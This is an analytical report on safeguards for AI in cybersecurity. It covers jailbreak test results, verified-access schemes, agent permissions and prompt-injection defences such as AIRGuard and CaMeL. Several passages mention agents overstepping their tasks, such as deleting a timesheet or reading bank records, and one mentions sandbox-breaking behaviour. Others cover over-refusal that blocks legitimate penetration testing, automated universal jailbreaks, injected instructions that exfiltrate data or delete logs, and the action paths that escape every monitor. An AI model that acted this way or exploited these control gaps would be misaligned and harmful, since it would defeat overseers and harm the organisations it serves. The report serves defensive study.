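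| Comparison | Weaker safeguards | Stronger safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Two models released six months apart, biological misuse | 10 minutes | More than 7 hours |
| Recent models from two companies, biological misuse | 30 minutes | More than ten times as long |
| One model, two kinds of misuse | 10 minutes (non-biological) | 5 hours (biological) |

In the first comparison, the older model could be jailbroken through a publicly known weakness, while the newer one required a new attack. This is progress, but the evidence comes from only one pair of models. AISI expects a novice would need far longer than its experts did. It did not measure whether the answers were correct or usable by a beginner, so a successful jailbreak in these tests does not mean that an attack would succeed.

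In 2025, companies had put their best safeguards around biology, where a request for dangerous help has fewer innocent explanations. Safeguards against other kinds of misuse were often much easier to bypass, which is worrying for network defenders. Using attacks from a public competition, AISI found that models' general ability accounted for only about a tenth of the variation in their resistance to attack, and companies' investment in safeguards seemed to matter much more.

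Later tests suggest that cyber safeguards have improved, but experts can still bypass them. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that the red team at the AI Security Institute (AISI) broke the safeguards on OpenAI's newest chatbot in about six hours. This was probably the test described in Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation*, in which a universal jailbreak produced prohibited content for every malicious cyber query that OpenAI had supplied, including in long agent tasks. In February 2026, AISI had announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If a program can find jailbreaks, the hours an expert needs to find one become a less reliable measure of safety.

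OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports an improvement in trained refusals, from a refusal rate of 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol to 91.5% for GPT-6 Astra on the company's cyber jailbreak tests. The comparison favors Astra because OpenAI used attacks designed to defeat its earlier models. To check that Astra had not simply learned to resist familiar attacks, OpenAI generated half of the prompts with an attacking model that it had kept out of training.

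A refusal rate of 91.5% is also less reassuring against someone who keeps trying. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, ten attempts would give a 59% chance that at least one worked (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, and this calculation excludes the classifiers and account monitoring. Those later stages help against repeated attempts because ten attempts on one account give the provider ten chances to notice.

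OpenAI then tested the model and its safeguards together. Older jailbreaks no longer led to working exploits on OpenAI's benchmark, but its automated search found new ones that got the model to help develop exploits. OpenAI added defences against these. One part of the search used computing equivalent to running a single Nvidia A100 chip for 200,000 hours, or about 23 years. Four private testing firms found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria, even though OpenAI told them at which stage its system had blocked their attempts. OpenAI still thinks some universal jailbreaks probably exist for any model of this kind, and aims to make finding them require a lot of resources.

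The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face provides little evidence about any of these filters because OpenAI ran that evaluation with its classifiers off. OpenAI believes its production safeguards at the time would have prevented the attack.

Anthropic's experience with Fable 5 shows why a good test result should not be trusted on its own. The model's safeguards blocked every offensive cyber task when testers did not try to evade them, according to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*. An automated attacker with 400 turns, which could backtrack and retry when blocked, succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. Most of these tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak on more realistic ones. SecurityWeek reports that outside researchers in a bug bounty spent more than 1,000 hours looking for a universal jailbreak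 and found none.

Within weeks, someone had found a jailbreak serious enough to prompt US export controls on the model. In *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, Poireault (2026) reported on 1 July that the models had returned with a new classifier, which blocked the technique in over 99% of cases. The bounty result may well have been accurate, since a jailbreak can do damage without being universal. The quick repair also shows that hosted models have an advantage, which is that the provider can change the safeguards for everyone at once.

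### The dual-use problem

A penetration tester and a criminal may both want an exploit for the same mail server. The tester needs it to prove that the flaw is real and that the client should fix it first. Changing how strict a misuse filter is will either help both of them or stop both.

Attackers are also rare among the people who ask, so even a filter with a low error rate can block far more legitimate requests than malicious ones. A hypothetical provider might receive a million security requests a day, 100 of them from attackers. If its filter caught 95% of the attackers' requests and wrongly blocked 1% of the others, it would stop 95 malicious requests and about 10,000 legitimate ones, so fewer than one blocked request in a hundred would come from an attacker. Even if the rate of wrongful blocks fell to 0.1%, the filter would still block about ten legitimate requests for every malicious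 one.

OpenAI's results show how much its restrictions hinder defenders. With standard access, Astra completed only 2.4% of tasks that called for a proof-of-concept exploit, which testers use to confirm a flaw, and 7.4% of tasks that simulated an attack for training or testing. OpenAI warns that its checks may also interrupt long-running tasks and work with no obvious link to security. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported this risk of false alarms before the model's release.

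Anthropic has made a similar choice. It acknowledges in *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) that its generally available models "block most cyber work", including models that security teams use every day for other purposes. Most customers probably notice little, since at least 95% of early Fable 5 sessions never triggered the switch to the weaker model. But that figure covers all users and doesn't reflect the experience of penetration testers, whose whole job falls into the blocked category.

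Better filters can block less legitimate work. Fable 5.1 kept its predecessor's blocks on risky dual-use requests, but Anthropic allowed it to look for vulnerabilities in source code. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests. Anthropic maintains that the safeguards are as strong as before, which would mean that many of the requests blocked earlier were harmless.

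This kind of improvement is limited because a filter that examines only the request has to treat a tester and a criminal the same way when they send identical requests. To tell them apart, the provider needs to know something about the person asking.

### How verified access works

In a verified access scheme, a provider checks in advance who applicants are and what work they do, then relaxes some of its safeguards for those it accepts.

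OpenAI calls its scheme Trusted Access for Cyber, or Daybreak. Organisations can apply for their teams, and individuals can verify their identity and request access. In May 2026 the company offered three levels, according to Business Today's *OpenAI takes on Anthropic's Claude Mythos with new cybersecurity AI system Daybreak* (2026). The public got GPT-5.5 with standard safeguards, verified defenders could use it for work such as analysing malware and testing patches, and a separate model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, was for specialised authorised work. OpenAI was more cautious with Astra, first giving its advanced cyber capabilities to a small group of testers and planning to expand access through a level called Daybreak Blue.

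Daybreak Blue makes a large difference to what Astra will do:

| Task | Standard access | Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|
| Create a proof-of-concept exploit | 2.4% completed | 92% completed |
| Simulate an attack (red-teaming) | 7.4% completed | 76.9% completed |

With Daybreak Blue, Astra also completed every task in a test of finding, analysing and patching vulnerabilities. Some limits remain, and in a separate test of arbitrary cyber requests it fully completed only 3.5%. OpenAI still monitors verified users and blocks the highest-risk kinds of help for everyone in the scheme.

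Anthropic offers its strongest model in two versions, Fable and Mythos. Both are the same underlying model, as explained in Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has strong cyber and biology safeguards and is open to everyone, while organisations that want Mythos have to apply. Anthropic first gave an early version of Mythos to about 150 organisations, starting in April 2026, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic launches powerful Fable 5 model publicly*. Many of them were part of Project Glasswing, which Anthropic set up for organisations that secure the most critical software.

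Since October 2026, security professionals have been able to apply to Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program for one of three levels of access, depending on their work. All three include Anthropic's most capable models, with fewer of the classifiers that block cyber requests. The use policy still applies after verification. A vetted tester still needs permission from the owner of each system, and the provider usually has to rely on the tester's statement that the owner gave it.

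### Objections to verified access

Most of the first organisations to get these models could already afford good security. A small hospital or an independent researcher may lack the time and paperwork to qualify, even though criminals attack small organisations too. OpenAI also restricts access in places it considers high-risk, so honest defenders there may be unable to get access at all.

Providers can reply that fixing a flaw in widely used software protects everyone who installs the patch, including people who never qualified for access. This is a good argument for giving the makers of such software early access, but that helps the hospital less, because it also needs to find mistakes in how it set up its own network. Opening the schemes to individuals and smaller teams, as both companies have started to do, answers the objection better, though it gives the provider many more applicants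 to check.

Defenders gain from restrictions only if they can use the time before attackers get similar tools. The AI Security Institute (AISI) calls this period an "adaptation buffer" and argues that safeguards are worthwhile even if they only delay misuse. The buffer may be short, since AISI found in July 2026 that recent open-weight models had cyber abilities similar to those of closed models released four to seven months earlier. Small organisations that get access near the end of that period will have little time to benefit.

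Verified access makes an account more valuable to a thief, because a request for an exploit that would almost always fail on an ordinary account would usually succeed with Daybreak Blue. OpenAI includes compromised accounts in its threat model and requires individual members to turn on its Advanced Account Security before they can use Daybreak Blue. This makes theft harder but doesn't stop a vetted employee who decides to attack someone. The provider has to rely on continued monitoring to catch such an employee, which is difficult when their normal work already looks like an attack.

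The schemes also give a few companies a lot of power over who may use the best tools for breaking into computers and defending them. These companies may not always base their decisions on safety alone. In *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a review of the system card, Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic's classifiers covered the development of rival frontier models as well as biology and cyber work. In a narrow set of cases, Anthropic had planned to alter such requests and steer the model's answers without telling the user. It dropped the secrecy within 48 hours after a strong public reaction, and users now see when the system moves them to a weaker model.

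Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic had legitimate reasons not to help its rivals, though he accepts that competition may have been one of them. The visible switch is an improvement because a defender who knows about a block can complain or use another product. A defender who gets a deliberately worse answer may not realise it, and could leave a flaw unfixed.

A public body could instead decide who qualifies for access, much as governments license people to handle explosives. That would make the decisions easier to challenge in court and stop a company from using them against competitors. But a government willing to retaliate against a critic, as Judge Lin found in Anthropic's case, would have another way to punish a company or researcher it disliked.

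## Permissions, identity and checks before each action

The organisation that deploys an agent, unlike the model's provider, controls the accounts the agent logs in with, the machines it can reach and the files it can change. The organisation can therefore limit the agent without relying on the agent's judgement. If the agent's account has no permission to delete a file, the agent cannot delete it, even when an attacker has hijacked the agent or a user has given it a malicious order.

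Most of these limits apply the rule of least privilege, which gives an agent only the access its current task needs. The *FMF Issue Brief on Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents* (2026), from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, lists least privilege among the established, deterministic controls that deployers can already use. A deterministic control always gives the same answer to the same request in the same circumstances. The group treats defences against prompt injection as unfinished work for developers.

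Least privilege is harder to apply to agents than to ordinary software. A payroll program does the same few things every month, so an administrator can list the access it needs. An agent chooses its steps as it goes, and a deployer who can't predict them may grant too much access to avoid interruptions. ASD's ACSC, the Australian agency that co-wrote the Five Eyes guidance, and its partners cite a calendar bot that can read everyone's meetings and an email assistant that can write to any inbox.

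### From identity to log entry

Suppose the hospital's security agent finds that someone has logged in to a nurse's account from abroad, and requests permission to lock it for an hour. A well-designed system takes several steps before and after any change to the account.

The hospital has to give the agent its own identity beforehand. The agencies recommend a separate cryptographic key or certificate for each agent, and a registry of approved agents. Systems then refuse any agent or key that is not in the registry. If five agents shared one account, investigators could not tell from the log which agent had deleted a file, and the hospital could not cut off one agent without cutting off the rest.

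For each task, the agent receives a credential, usually a digital token that it presents to other systems. The agencies advise replacing permanent keys with credentials that cover only specific resources and operations and expire when the job ends. The hospital's agent might get a token, valid for fifteen minutes, that lets it read login records and lock one ordinary account. A thief who found the token the next day couldn't use it. The short lifetime doesn't protect against someone who hijacks the agent during those fifteen minutes, because the agent still holds a valid token.

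When the model's output calls for an action, the harness turns it into a structured request that lists the agent, the person it is working for, the action and the target. Here, the person is the analyst who asked for the investigation, the action is a one-hour lock, and the target is the nurse's account.

The request goes to a policy decision point, a component outside the agent that allows or denies each action. It allows the request only if the agent is in the registry and holds a valid token, the analyst has the authority to lock accounts, one-hour locks are among the agent's permitted actions, and the target is an ordinary account rather than, for example, the one that runs the pharmacy system. The analyst therefore can't use the agent to exceed their own authority or to do work outside the agent's job.

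The agencies want this check on every request because an approval can go out of date. The analyst may have moved to another department since the agent started, or the agent may have finished the task that justified its access.

The decision point allows the lock, denies it or refers it to a person, and the harness or the target system enforces the decision. In uncertain cases, the agencies want the agent to stop and escalate by default. This is sensible for most work but has a drawback in network defence. If a central decision point fails during an attack, every agent that depends on it stops, including those defending the network.

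Finally, the harness records the request, the answer and the result in a log that the agent cannot change. The agencies advise reviewing denied actions as a priority. A denial may be the first sign of a hijacking, or it may show that a rule is blocking legitimate work.

For agents that create other agents, the agencies would also bar an agent from changing its own privileges, and let it pass on authority only with an expiry time and a record of who granted what. Otherwise, a temporary permission could be passed down a chain of agents that nobody is tracking and remain in use after the task ends.

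Checking a few fields against a list takes little time compared with a call to a large model. Writing the rules and keeping them current is the larger burden. When the rules are too tight, legitimate jobs fail and staff are tempted to grant broad access to stop the complaints. In the agencies' invented case of the procurement agent, the company had granted broad access for this reason, "to reduce friction".

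### The patching agent and the firewall logs

The Five Eyes guidance describes an agent that installs security patches on company devices and can write to any part of their file systems. A malicious insider from outside the privileged IT group asks the agent to patch every device and adds, "while you are at it, please clean up the firewall logs". Those logs may hold the only record of what the insider has sent out of the network.

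If the agent has broad permissions, it installs the patches and deletes the logs. The insider has used the agent's access to do something their own account would not allow, without any hidden instructions or tampering with the model. Security engineers call this a confused deputy problem. The model provider's filters would probably not help, since deleting logs is ordinary maintenance.

Checking the requester's authority works better. The harness sends the policy decision point two requests, each with the insider's name attached. The patching can go ahead if the company has already approved it for every device. The decision point denies the deletion because the insider has no right to delete the logs. This works only if the requester's identity stays with each request until it reaches the decision point. A request that carries only the agent's name looks like routine maintenance by a trusted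 tool.

This check does not stop an insider who has authority over the logs, such as a firewall administrator hiding a mistake. The agencies therefore also recommend quarantining every request to delete logs or audit records until a person has reviewed and approved it.

| Set-up | Insider with no authority over logs | Insider with authority over logs |
|---|---|---|
| Broad permissions | Logs deleted | Logs deleted |
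| Check on the requester's authority | Deletion denied | Logs deleted |
| Quarantine for log deletion | Deletion held for review | Deletion held for review |

The quarantine rule also covers deletions made without bad intent, such as an agent's attempt to free disk space. But firewalls write logs constantly, and someone has to remove the old ones, so a reviewer could face a long queue of harmless requests. A company can avoid most of these requests by having an ordinary scheduled program delete logs past a fixed age.

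It can also remove the patching agent's access to the logs. Installing patches may require wide write access on each device, but it never requires deleting the firewall's records. If the firewall sends its logs to a separate server where the agent has no account, the agent can't carry out the insider's request, however it is worded.

### The harness and the Australian guidance

These checks depend heavily on the harness. On 13 July 2026, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), Australia's signals intelligence and cyber security agency, published updated guidance on harnesses (Digital Policy Alert, *Signals Directorate published updated guidance on AI model harnesses*, 2026). Like Liu, ASD (2026) stresses that an agent's ability depends on the harness as well as the model, and it argues that mid-tier models in a capable harness can match the best models.

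The update mainly covers how harnesses can help defenders. One example is Microsoft's MDASH, in which more than 100 specialised agents look for software flaws, debate them and prove that attackers could exploit them. ASD also warns that attackers can use harnesses.

Harnesses also differ greatly in how well they resist attack. *Your agent detected the attack and ran it anyway* (Churchill, 2026) summarises HarnessRisk, a benchmark of 128 cases. Each case pairs a harmless user request with a hostile instruction hidden in material the agent handles. The share of attempts that achieved the attacker's goal ranged from 12.6% to 80.9%, depending on the harness.

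The score for useful work stayed between 75% and 97.6%, so a user who checked only whether the job was done would have missed many of the attacks. Some configurations detected the risk in more than 90% of runs and the attacks still succeeded, so detection has to be connected to something that stops the action.

ASD considers prompt injection impossible to fix and urges organisations to put controls in the harness, according to iTnews' *ASD says prompt injection in AI cannot be fixed*. Filters can still reduce the number of successful injections. The Five Eyes agencies recommend screening everything an agent reads for malicious instructions and setting a clear order of priority among its instruction sources. But if ASD is right, a deployer has to assume that some injections will succeed and set the agent's permissions so that they can do little harm.

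In *ASD releases new guidance on the agentic AI harnesses*, the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD) announced separate guidance on how the harness affects security, governance and operational risk. Its general advice on agents has also become slightly more permissive. The joint guidance it co-wrote in May restricts agents to low-risk tasks, but on 24 July ASD (2026) advised organisations to start with lower-risk uses before expanding an agent's autonomy and privileges.

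### Fixed rules, model judges and data tracking

A policy decision point can distinguish permitted actions from forbidden ones by applying rules written in advance, having a second model judge the action, or tracking where the data behind the action came from.

**Fixed rules** are the most predictable. *guardscope* (Toyoda, Leung and U, 2026), a study of how much runtime controls check, describes two research systems that use them, AgentSpec and Progent. In AgentSpec, each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. For example, when the patching agent is about to delete a file (the trigger), a rule might check whether the file is a log (the condition) and, if so, hold the request for review (the response). Progent's rules cover tool names and the details passed to the tools, such as a file path or an email address. During a task, its policy can become narrower but never wider.

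A fixed rule gives every matching request the same answer, no matter how persuasive the email that prompted it. This holds only for requests that reach the check, and the rule itself can still be bad. For example, a rule that allows email to anyone in the company also allows an agent to send the salary file to the wrong colleague. Fixed rules add little delay, but they make an agent less useful when they block a harmless step that a task requires but nobody anticipated. This could happen often when an agent investigates a new kind of attack.

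**A second model as judge** can handle cases that no rule covers. The Five Eyes agencies recommend a second agent that checks new tasks against policy before the first agent carries them out. Such a judge might detect that deleting logs has nothing to do with installing patches, even if no rule mentioned logs.

However, the judge model can be wrong. It may read the same hostile text as the agent and be misled too, especially if both use the same underlying model. Each review also requires another model call, which seriously delays an agent that makes several requests a second. A deployer can reduce the delay by sending only sensitive actions to the judge, but then needs another way to identify those actions.

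Some systems combine a model with fixed rules. ShieldAgent, for example, uses a model to extract rules from an organisation's policy documents, then tests sequences of actions against them. The rules make the decisions easier to inspect, but someone still has to check that the model extracted them correctly.

**Data tracking** gives the strongest protection against prompt injection. The best-known system, CaMeL, works out from the user's request what the agent may do and controls how data flows between the steps. Suppose an administrator asks an agent to summarise a support ticket and email the summary to the head of IT, but the ticket contains an instruction to send it to an outside address as well. CaMeL records that this address came from the ticket, and its policy forbids sending email to addresses from untrusted sources. It therefore doesn't send the summary to that address, although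 the ticket can still influence what the summary says.

This protection holds even if the model treats the instruction as legitimate, provided that the labels and policies are correct. It does not stop a malicious user, because CaMeL treats the user's request as trusted. CaMeL would therefore not have protected the firewall logs from an insider whose request it accepted as the user's.

Data tracking is also a poor fit for some security work. An agent investigating an intrusion has to act on information from hostile material. For example, the name of the machine it should isolate may appear only in an alert that the attacker could have influenced. If the policy forbids acting on such data, the agent can't do its job, but if the policy allows it, the attacker may be able to choose which machine the agent isolates. This may be one reason for slow adoption. Sophos noted in *Inside the lethal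 trifecta* that no mainstream agent harness had adopted CaMeL.

Later systems are meant to be more flexible. ARGUS, from 2026, checks whether trustworthy evidence supports each of the agent's decisions. APPA adds ways for the agent to recover, and AgentFlow combines tracking with a language for writing rules about how data may move. A related defence, MELON, runs the agent again with the user's request masked and compares the two sets of actions. If the agent takes the same action without the user's request, something it read probably prompted that action. The second run requires more computing and can add delay.

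### AIRGuard's test results

Qin, Zhuang and colleagues (2026) combine elements of all three approaches in *AIRGuard*. They start from a failure they call authority confusion, in which an agent treats something it has read as permission to act. For example, a document might describe an outside web address as an "audit" service, but that description does not authorise the agent to send reports there. In AIRGuard, only the user's task, a trusted policy or explicit consent can authorise an action with outside effects.

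AIRGuard first translates each tool call into a common form that records the kind of action, its target, its expected effect and the material that prompted it. One rule can then cover several tools that do the same thing. AIRGuard compares the action with a record of who granted the agent's authority, which targets and actions it covers, and when it expires. A web page or a tool's output can never count as a source of authority. The authority for a single step may be narrower than that for the whole task, but never wider.

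For sensitive actions, AIRGuard also estimates the risk. It may inspect a script before the agent runs it, to see whether it reads passwords or contacts an outside server. The estimate can make the decision stricter but can't approve anything outside the agent's authority. This is a good way to use an unreliable estimate, because an attacker who manipulates it gains no new permissions. AIRGuard also keeps a record of earlier steps, so it can stop a dangerous sequence, such as reading a secret and then sending data out, even if each step looks acceptable on its own.

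Qin and colleagues ran an ablation, an experiment that removes part of a system and measures the effect, to find out how much the enforcement contributes. The test set, DTAP-150, has 150 tasks in coding, file systems, finance, law and telecommunications. Fifty are benign, fifty are directly malicious and fifty contain indirect attacks. The agent used GPT-5.4-mini. Attack success is the share of malicious tasks in which the attack worked, and usefulness is the share of benign tasks the agent completed.

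| Set-up | Attack success | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 22% | 86% |
| AIRGuard's policy in the prompt only | 17% | 86% |
| Full AIRGuard | 4% | 75% |

Telling the model the rules had little effect. The difference between 22% and 17% is only five attacks out of 100 and could be due to chance. Enforcing the rules outside the model reduced the number of harmful attacks from 22 to 4, but it also lowered task completion by 11 percentage points. A model that graded the runs found clearly overdefensive behaviour, such as refusing a legitimate task, in 6% of benign tasks. The rest of the drop probably came from tasks where the guard blocked a step the agent needed.

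In one case from another test, a helper script would have inserted a hidden note into a presentation. AIRGuard prevented the script from running, but it had also blocked the agent from reading its own working folder, and the agent gave up on the task, which would have left the user without a presentation.

The cost in usefulness depends on the work. On AgentTrap, a set of 91 attacks and 50 benign tasks involving add-on instructions and helper files, AIRGuard cut attack success from 36.3% to 5.5% with Claude Sonnet 4.6, while usefulness fell only from 88% to 84%. On DTAP-150 the loss was larger with all four models tested, and the rival defences lost even more:

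| Set-up on DTAP-150, range across four models | Attack success | Usefulness |
|---|---|---|
| No defence | 7–27% | 86–94% |
| AIRGuard | 1–6% | 72–78% |
| ARGUS | 1–7% | 52–60% |
| MELON | 5–7% | 42–52% |

Qin and colleagues built one of the systems in this comparison, so an independent test would be more convincing. Still, the attack figures for AIRGuard and ARGUS are close, and ARGUS's was slightly lower with one model. AIRGuard's main advantage on this test is letting more legitimate work through.

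In AgentTrap tests with two GPT models, AIRGuard let through 8 attacks with one model and 9 with the other, mostly because it did not identify the decisive action as risky. ARGUS let through 20 and 23. In about half of those, it blocked part of the attack, but the attack still reached its goal. Counting blocked actions would therefore overstate how well a defence works.

### Actions that no control checks

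AIRGuard can check only the actions that the harness passes to it before they run. When an agent uses a tool to run a program, that program may take further actions, which may never appear as separate requests.

Toyoda and colleagues identified 15 paths by which an agent's output can take effect. Some are tool calls, and others include writing a file directly or opening a network connection. The team then worked out which paths each common arrangement of controls can check. A basic gateway, which sits between the agent and its remote tools, checks only one of the 15, and a harness's own permission system checks five.

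Five of the 15 paths escape every control outside the kernel, the core of the operating system, which handles nearly all file and network operations. Adding more controls of the same kinds doesn't help, because they can't examine those actions from where they are placed. A control in the kernel could, in principle, check 13 of the 15.

The team tested this with seven tool calls and eight direct operations, such as writing files, starting programs or accessing credentials. They replayed these 15 actions from a fixed script, without a live model, and used a separate sensor in the kernel to record what happened. Together, harness permissions and a gateway checked all seven tool calls but none of the eight direct operations.

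ActPlane, a control in the kernel, had almost the opposite result. It checked seven of the direct operations but missed one network action and all seven tool calls. The two arrangements together would have checked 14 of the 15 actions if each performed as it did alone. Toyoda and colleagues recommend combining controls at different layers, though most of the products they classified are gateways or work inside the harness.

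Eight of the 15 actions went unchecked, but real controls may miss a different share of what agents do, because the researchers chose which actions to test. Those actions covered only four of the 15 paths, and an agent in normal use might make mostly tool calls. An action counted as "checked" if it reached a control, even if the control made the wrong decision.

Each layer also has different information. A kernel control can detect that a program is opening a firewall log, but it has no information about who asked for this or why. A harness has more information about the request but can miss what happens inside a program. For the patching agent, the company could use the harness to check the requester's authority, and rely on file permissions to stop the agent's account from altering the logs by any path.

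### Repeated attempts against the same defence

An attack success rate of 4% is an average over single attempts, and determined attackers make more than one. As with repeated jailbreak attempts, the chance of at least one success grows quickly. If the attempts are independent, that chance is about 50% after 17 attempts (1 − 0.96¹⁷) and 87% after 50.

By the same calculation, an attacker would need about three attempts for an even chance of success against the undefended agent, four against the agent with the policy in its prompt, and 17 against the agent with AIRGuard. This is a real improvement, particularly if a person has to prepare each attempt by hand, but it matters much less if a program can send hundreds of emails in an hour.

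Even the 4% is uncertain because it comes from four successes in 100 malicious tasks. By ordinary statistical standards, the true rate for similar tasks could be anywhere from about 1% to 10%. The chance that at least one of seventeen attempts succeeds would then be between 16% and 83%.

Independence is also a crude assumption. The 4% is the share of different tasks on which an attack worked, and it doesn't measure how often the same attack would work if repeated. Suppose four of the 100 attacks always work and the other 96 never do. An attacker who picks one at random and repeats it 17 times still has a 4% chance of success. An attacker who tries 17 different attacks has a 53% chance of finding one that works, and can then use it every time.

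Attackers may also learn something about the rules from a denial, so later attempts can have a better chance than the first. Defenders can learn from blocked attempts too, and AIRGuard includes them in its record of earlier steps. The Five Eyes agencies recommend automatically restricting an agent's permissions after unexpected behaviour. Repeated attempts could then become harder, unless the attacker can start again with a new session or a different target.

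Test sets usually contain attacks written before the test, whereas a determined attacker designs attacks for the defence in use. Researchers who adapted their attacks to published defences have often broken through far more easily than the original results suggested. Toyoda and colleagues cite one exception, an adaptive test in which Progent held up. However, that test used a single attack template, so it is weak evidence of how Progent would perform against an attacker who can try many.

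The agent's permissions still matter because some attempts to get past the check will probably succeed. An attacker who fools the hospital's agent can do whatever its current token allows. If the token can only lock one ordinary account for an hour, a nurse loses access for that hour and the action is logged. With a token that can administer the whole network, one success in 17 attempts may be enough to close the hospital.

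## Human approval and degrees of autonomy

When its rules do not settle a case, a policy decision point can refer the action to a person. But a person can check only a limited number of actions in a day, and an attacker may act before the person replies. An organisation therefore has to choose which actions to refer.

### Three degrees of oversight

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), one of the agencies behind the Five Eyes guidance, published interim advice on this choice on 20 August 2026, after several incidents in which AI systems took actions nobody had approved. Turner's *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security* describes the three degrees of human involvement in the advice. The tasks below are invented examples for the hospital's agent.

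| Degree | What the person does | Suitable task |
|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Approves each action before it happens | Disconnecting a server that a ward depends on |
| On the loop | Watches and can intervene | Locking ordinary accounts for up to an hour |
| Out of the loop | Takes no part while the agent acts | Summarising published threat reports overnight |

The hospital can give one agent all three degrees of autonomy, depending on the action. A poor summary changes nothing on the network. A wrongly locked account is a nuisance, but the analyst on duty can unlock it. Disconnecting a ward server may hurt someone before anyone reconnects it.

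A person on the loop has less control than it may seem. An agent that makes several requests a second can finish a harmful action before its supervisor has read the first line of the log. The supervisor can prevent the next action, but often not the one that showed something was wrong.

### Autonomy before controls

NCSC wants organisations to decide how much autonomy an agent needs, and how much risk they will accept, before they choose controls. The right controls depend on what the agent could do wrong. If the hospital needs only suggestions from the agent, it can deny the agent permission to lock accounts and avoid most of the approval process. If it chose controls first, it might buy a product with an approval button and assume that the button made any amount of autonomy acceptable.

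The organisation should then work out how the agent could fail, write down what is in and out of scope, and set "red lines" that the agent must not cross. If the organisation could not tolerate the consequences of a failure, NCSC advises adding safeguards to those built into the model. The agent's instructions should also state when to stop and ask. In long tasks, the organisation may need to repeat critical instructions because the agent can lose them when its software compresses older text.

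Mascellino (2026) adds in *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* that organisations should regularly reassess whether an agent's autonomy still fits the risk they accept. NCSC's position seems to have softened since May, when it and its partners restricted agents to low-risk tasks. The August advice also covers higher-risk deployments, presumably because organisations are going ahead with them anyway.

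### Where to place approval points

ASD's ACSC and its partners recommend classifying an agent's actions by impact, likelihood and reversibility. Mistaken account locks may be fairly common but delay a nurse by an hour at most, while mistakenly deleting the only copy of a firewall log may be rare but can't be undone. The agencies want a person to approve actions where an error would have serious consequences, such as system resets, outbound network connections and deletion of critical records.

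The agencies also want the system's designers or operators, not the agent, to decide which actions need approval. An agent that classified its own actions could mistakenly let a dangerous one proceed without approval, and an attacker who had hijacked the agent could have it label a theft as routine maintenance. The agencies suggest that several agents approve actions with moderate stakes, and they want a person's approval as well when the stakes are high.

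Autonomy can then grow in stages. The hospital's agent might spend a month only proposing account locks. If the analysts rarely disagree with it, the agent could start locking accounts itself, first during office hours, when more people are available to supervise, as NCSC notes, and later at night. If it locks out a surgeon during an operation, the hospital should let it only propose locks again until someone has found the cause.

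A clean record during the trial is weaker evidence than it looks. If analysts check 300 proposals and find no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 1%, at the usual 95% confidence level. The analysts may also have stopped reading the proposals. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of how software practitioners make permission decisions, concludes that repeated approval may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to keep moving rather than growing trust. This is a problem for any tool that learns what to allow from past approvals. The hospital could test its analysts by slipping in a few deliberately wrong proposals and counting how many they catch.

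### The arithmetic of review

Suppose an agent proposes 2,000 actions a day and a person needs 30 seconds to check each one. Checking them all would take almost 17 hours a day, which is more than two full-time analysts could do. Checking only the riskiest 5%, or 100 actions, would take 50 minutes.

This saving is safe only if the harmful actions are in that 5%. Suppose 20 of the 2,000 actions are harmful. If the ranking puts 18 of them in the top 100, the other two run without review. If the ranking were no better than chance, the analyst would still review 100 actions, but on average only one would be harmful and the other 19 harmful actions would run without review.

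Reviewers also make mistakes. If the analyst recognises 60% of the harmful actions they see, they would stop about 11 of the 20 with the good ranking (18 × 0.6 = 10.8). They would stop 12 by checking everything, if they stayed equally alert for all 17 hours. If fatigue pushed their detection rate below 54%, they would stop fewer harmful actions by checking all 2,000 than by checking 100.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) makes the same point with a thought experiment about two guards for a coding agent. One guard refers five actions to its reviewer, who reads each carefully. The other refers hundreds. By the three-hundredth harmless request, its reviewer is clicking "approve" out of habit and lets a malicious action through. The paper therefore treats human attention as a limited budget.

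A model's confidence is a far from perfect guide to which cases a person should review. Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, had a language model sort software tools by what they could do, such as spend money or delete data, and simulated a ban on each kind of action. The model let through 14% of the tools that a ban should have stopped and stopped 4% of those it should have allowed. Referring uncertain cases to a person reduced the misses to 11% but raised the unnecessary interruptions to 7%. In the remaining misses, the model was confident but wrong. Yan used ordinary tool descriptions, whereas an attacker would write misleading ones.

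### Evidence on whether approval works

Yan also measured how well people catch an agent that exceeds its task. In August 2026, 113 people from outside the software industry supervised an agent through the same simulated day of email, travel and shopping. Of its 18 actions, seven went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading bank transactions to help with a travel budget. One group approved or denied every action. A second group decided only on the actions that a model referred to them. The third group set their own rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for each of four kinds of action.

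| Set-up | Average requests per person | Overreaching actions that went ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Person decides every action | 18 | 40% |
| Model refers some actions | 10 | 46% |
| Person's own standing rules | 10.9 | 60% |

Some of the overreaching actions were harmless, such as calling the airport to confirm a flight. Nearly nine in ten of the people who decided on every action approved that call. Excluding it, they still approved about a third of the overreaching actions, including the permanent deletion of an old timesheet.

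The second group's result suggests that a better ranking may not solve the problem. The model referred all seven overreaching actions to these participants, and they still approved almost half. The people with standing rules could have banned whole kinds of action, but they chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules and then approved two thirds of the overreaching actions referred to them. Participants in all three groups reported a strong sense of control, so an organisation can't learn much by asking its staff whether they feel in charge.

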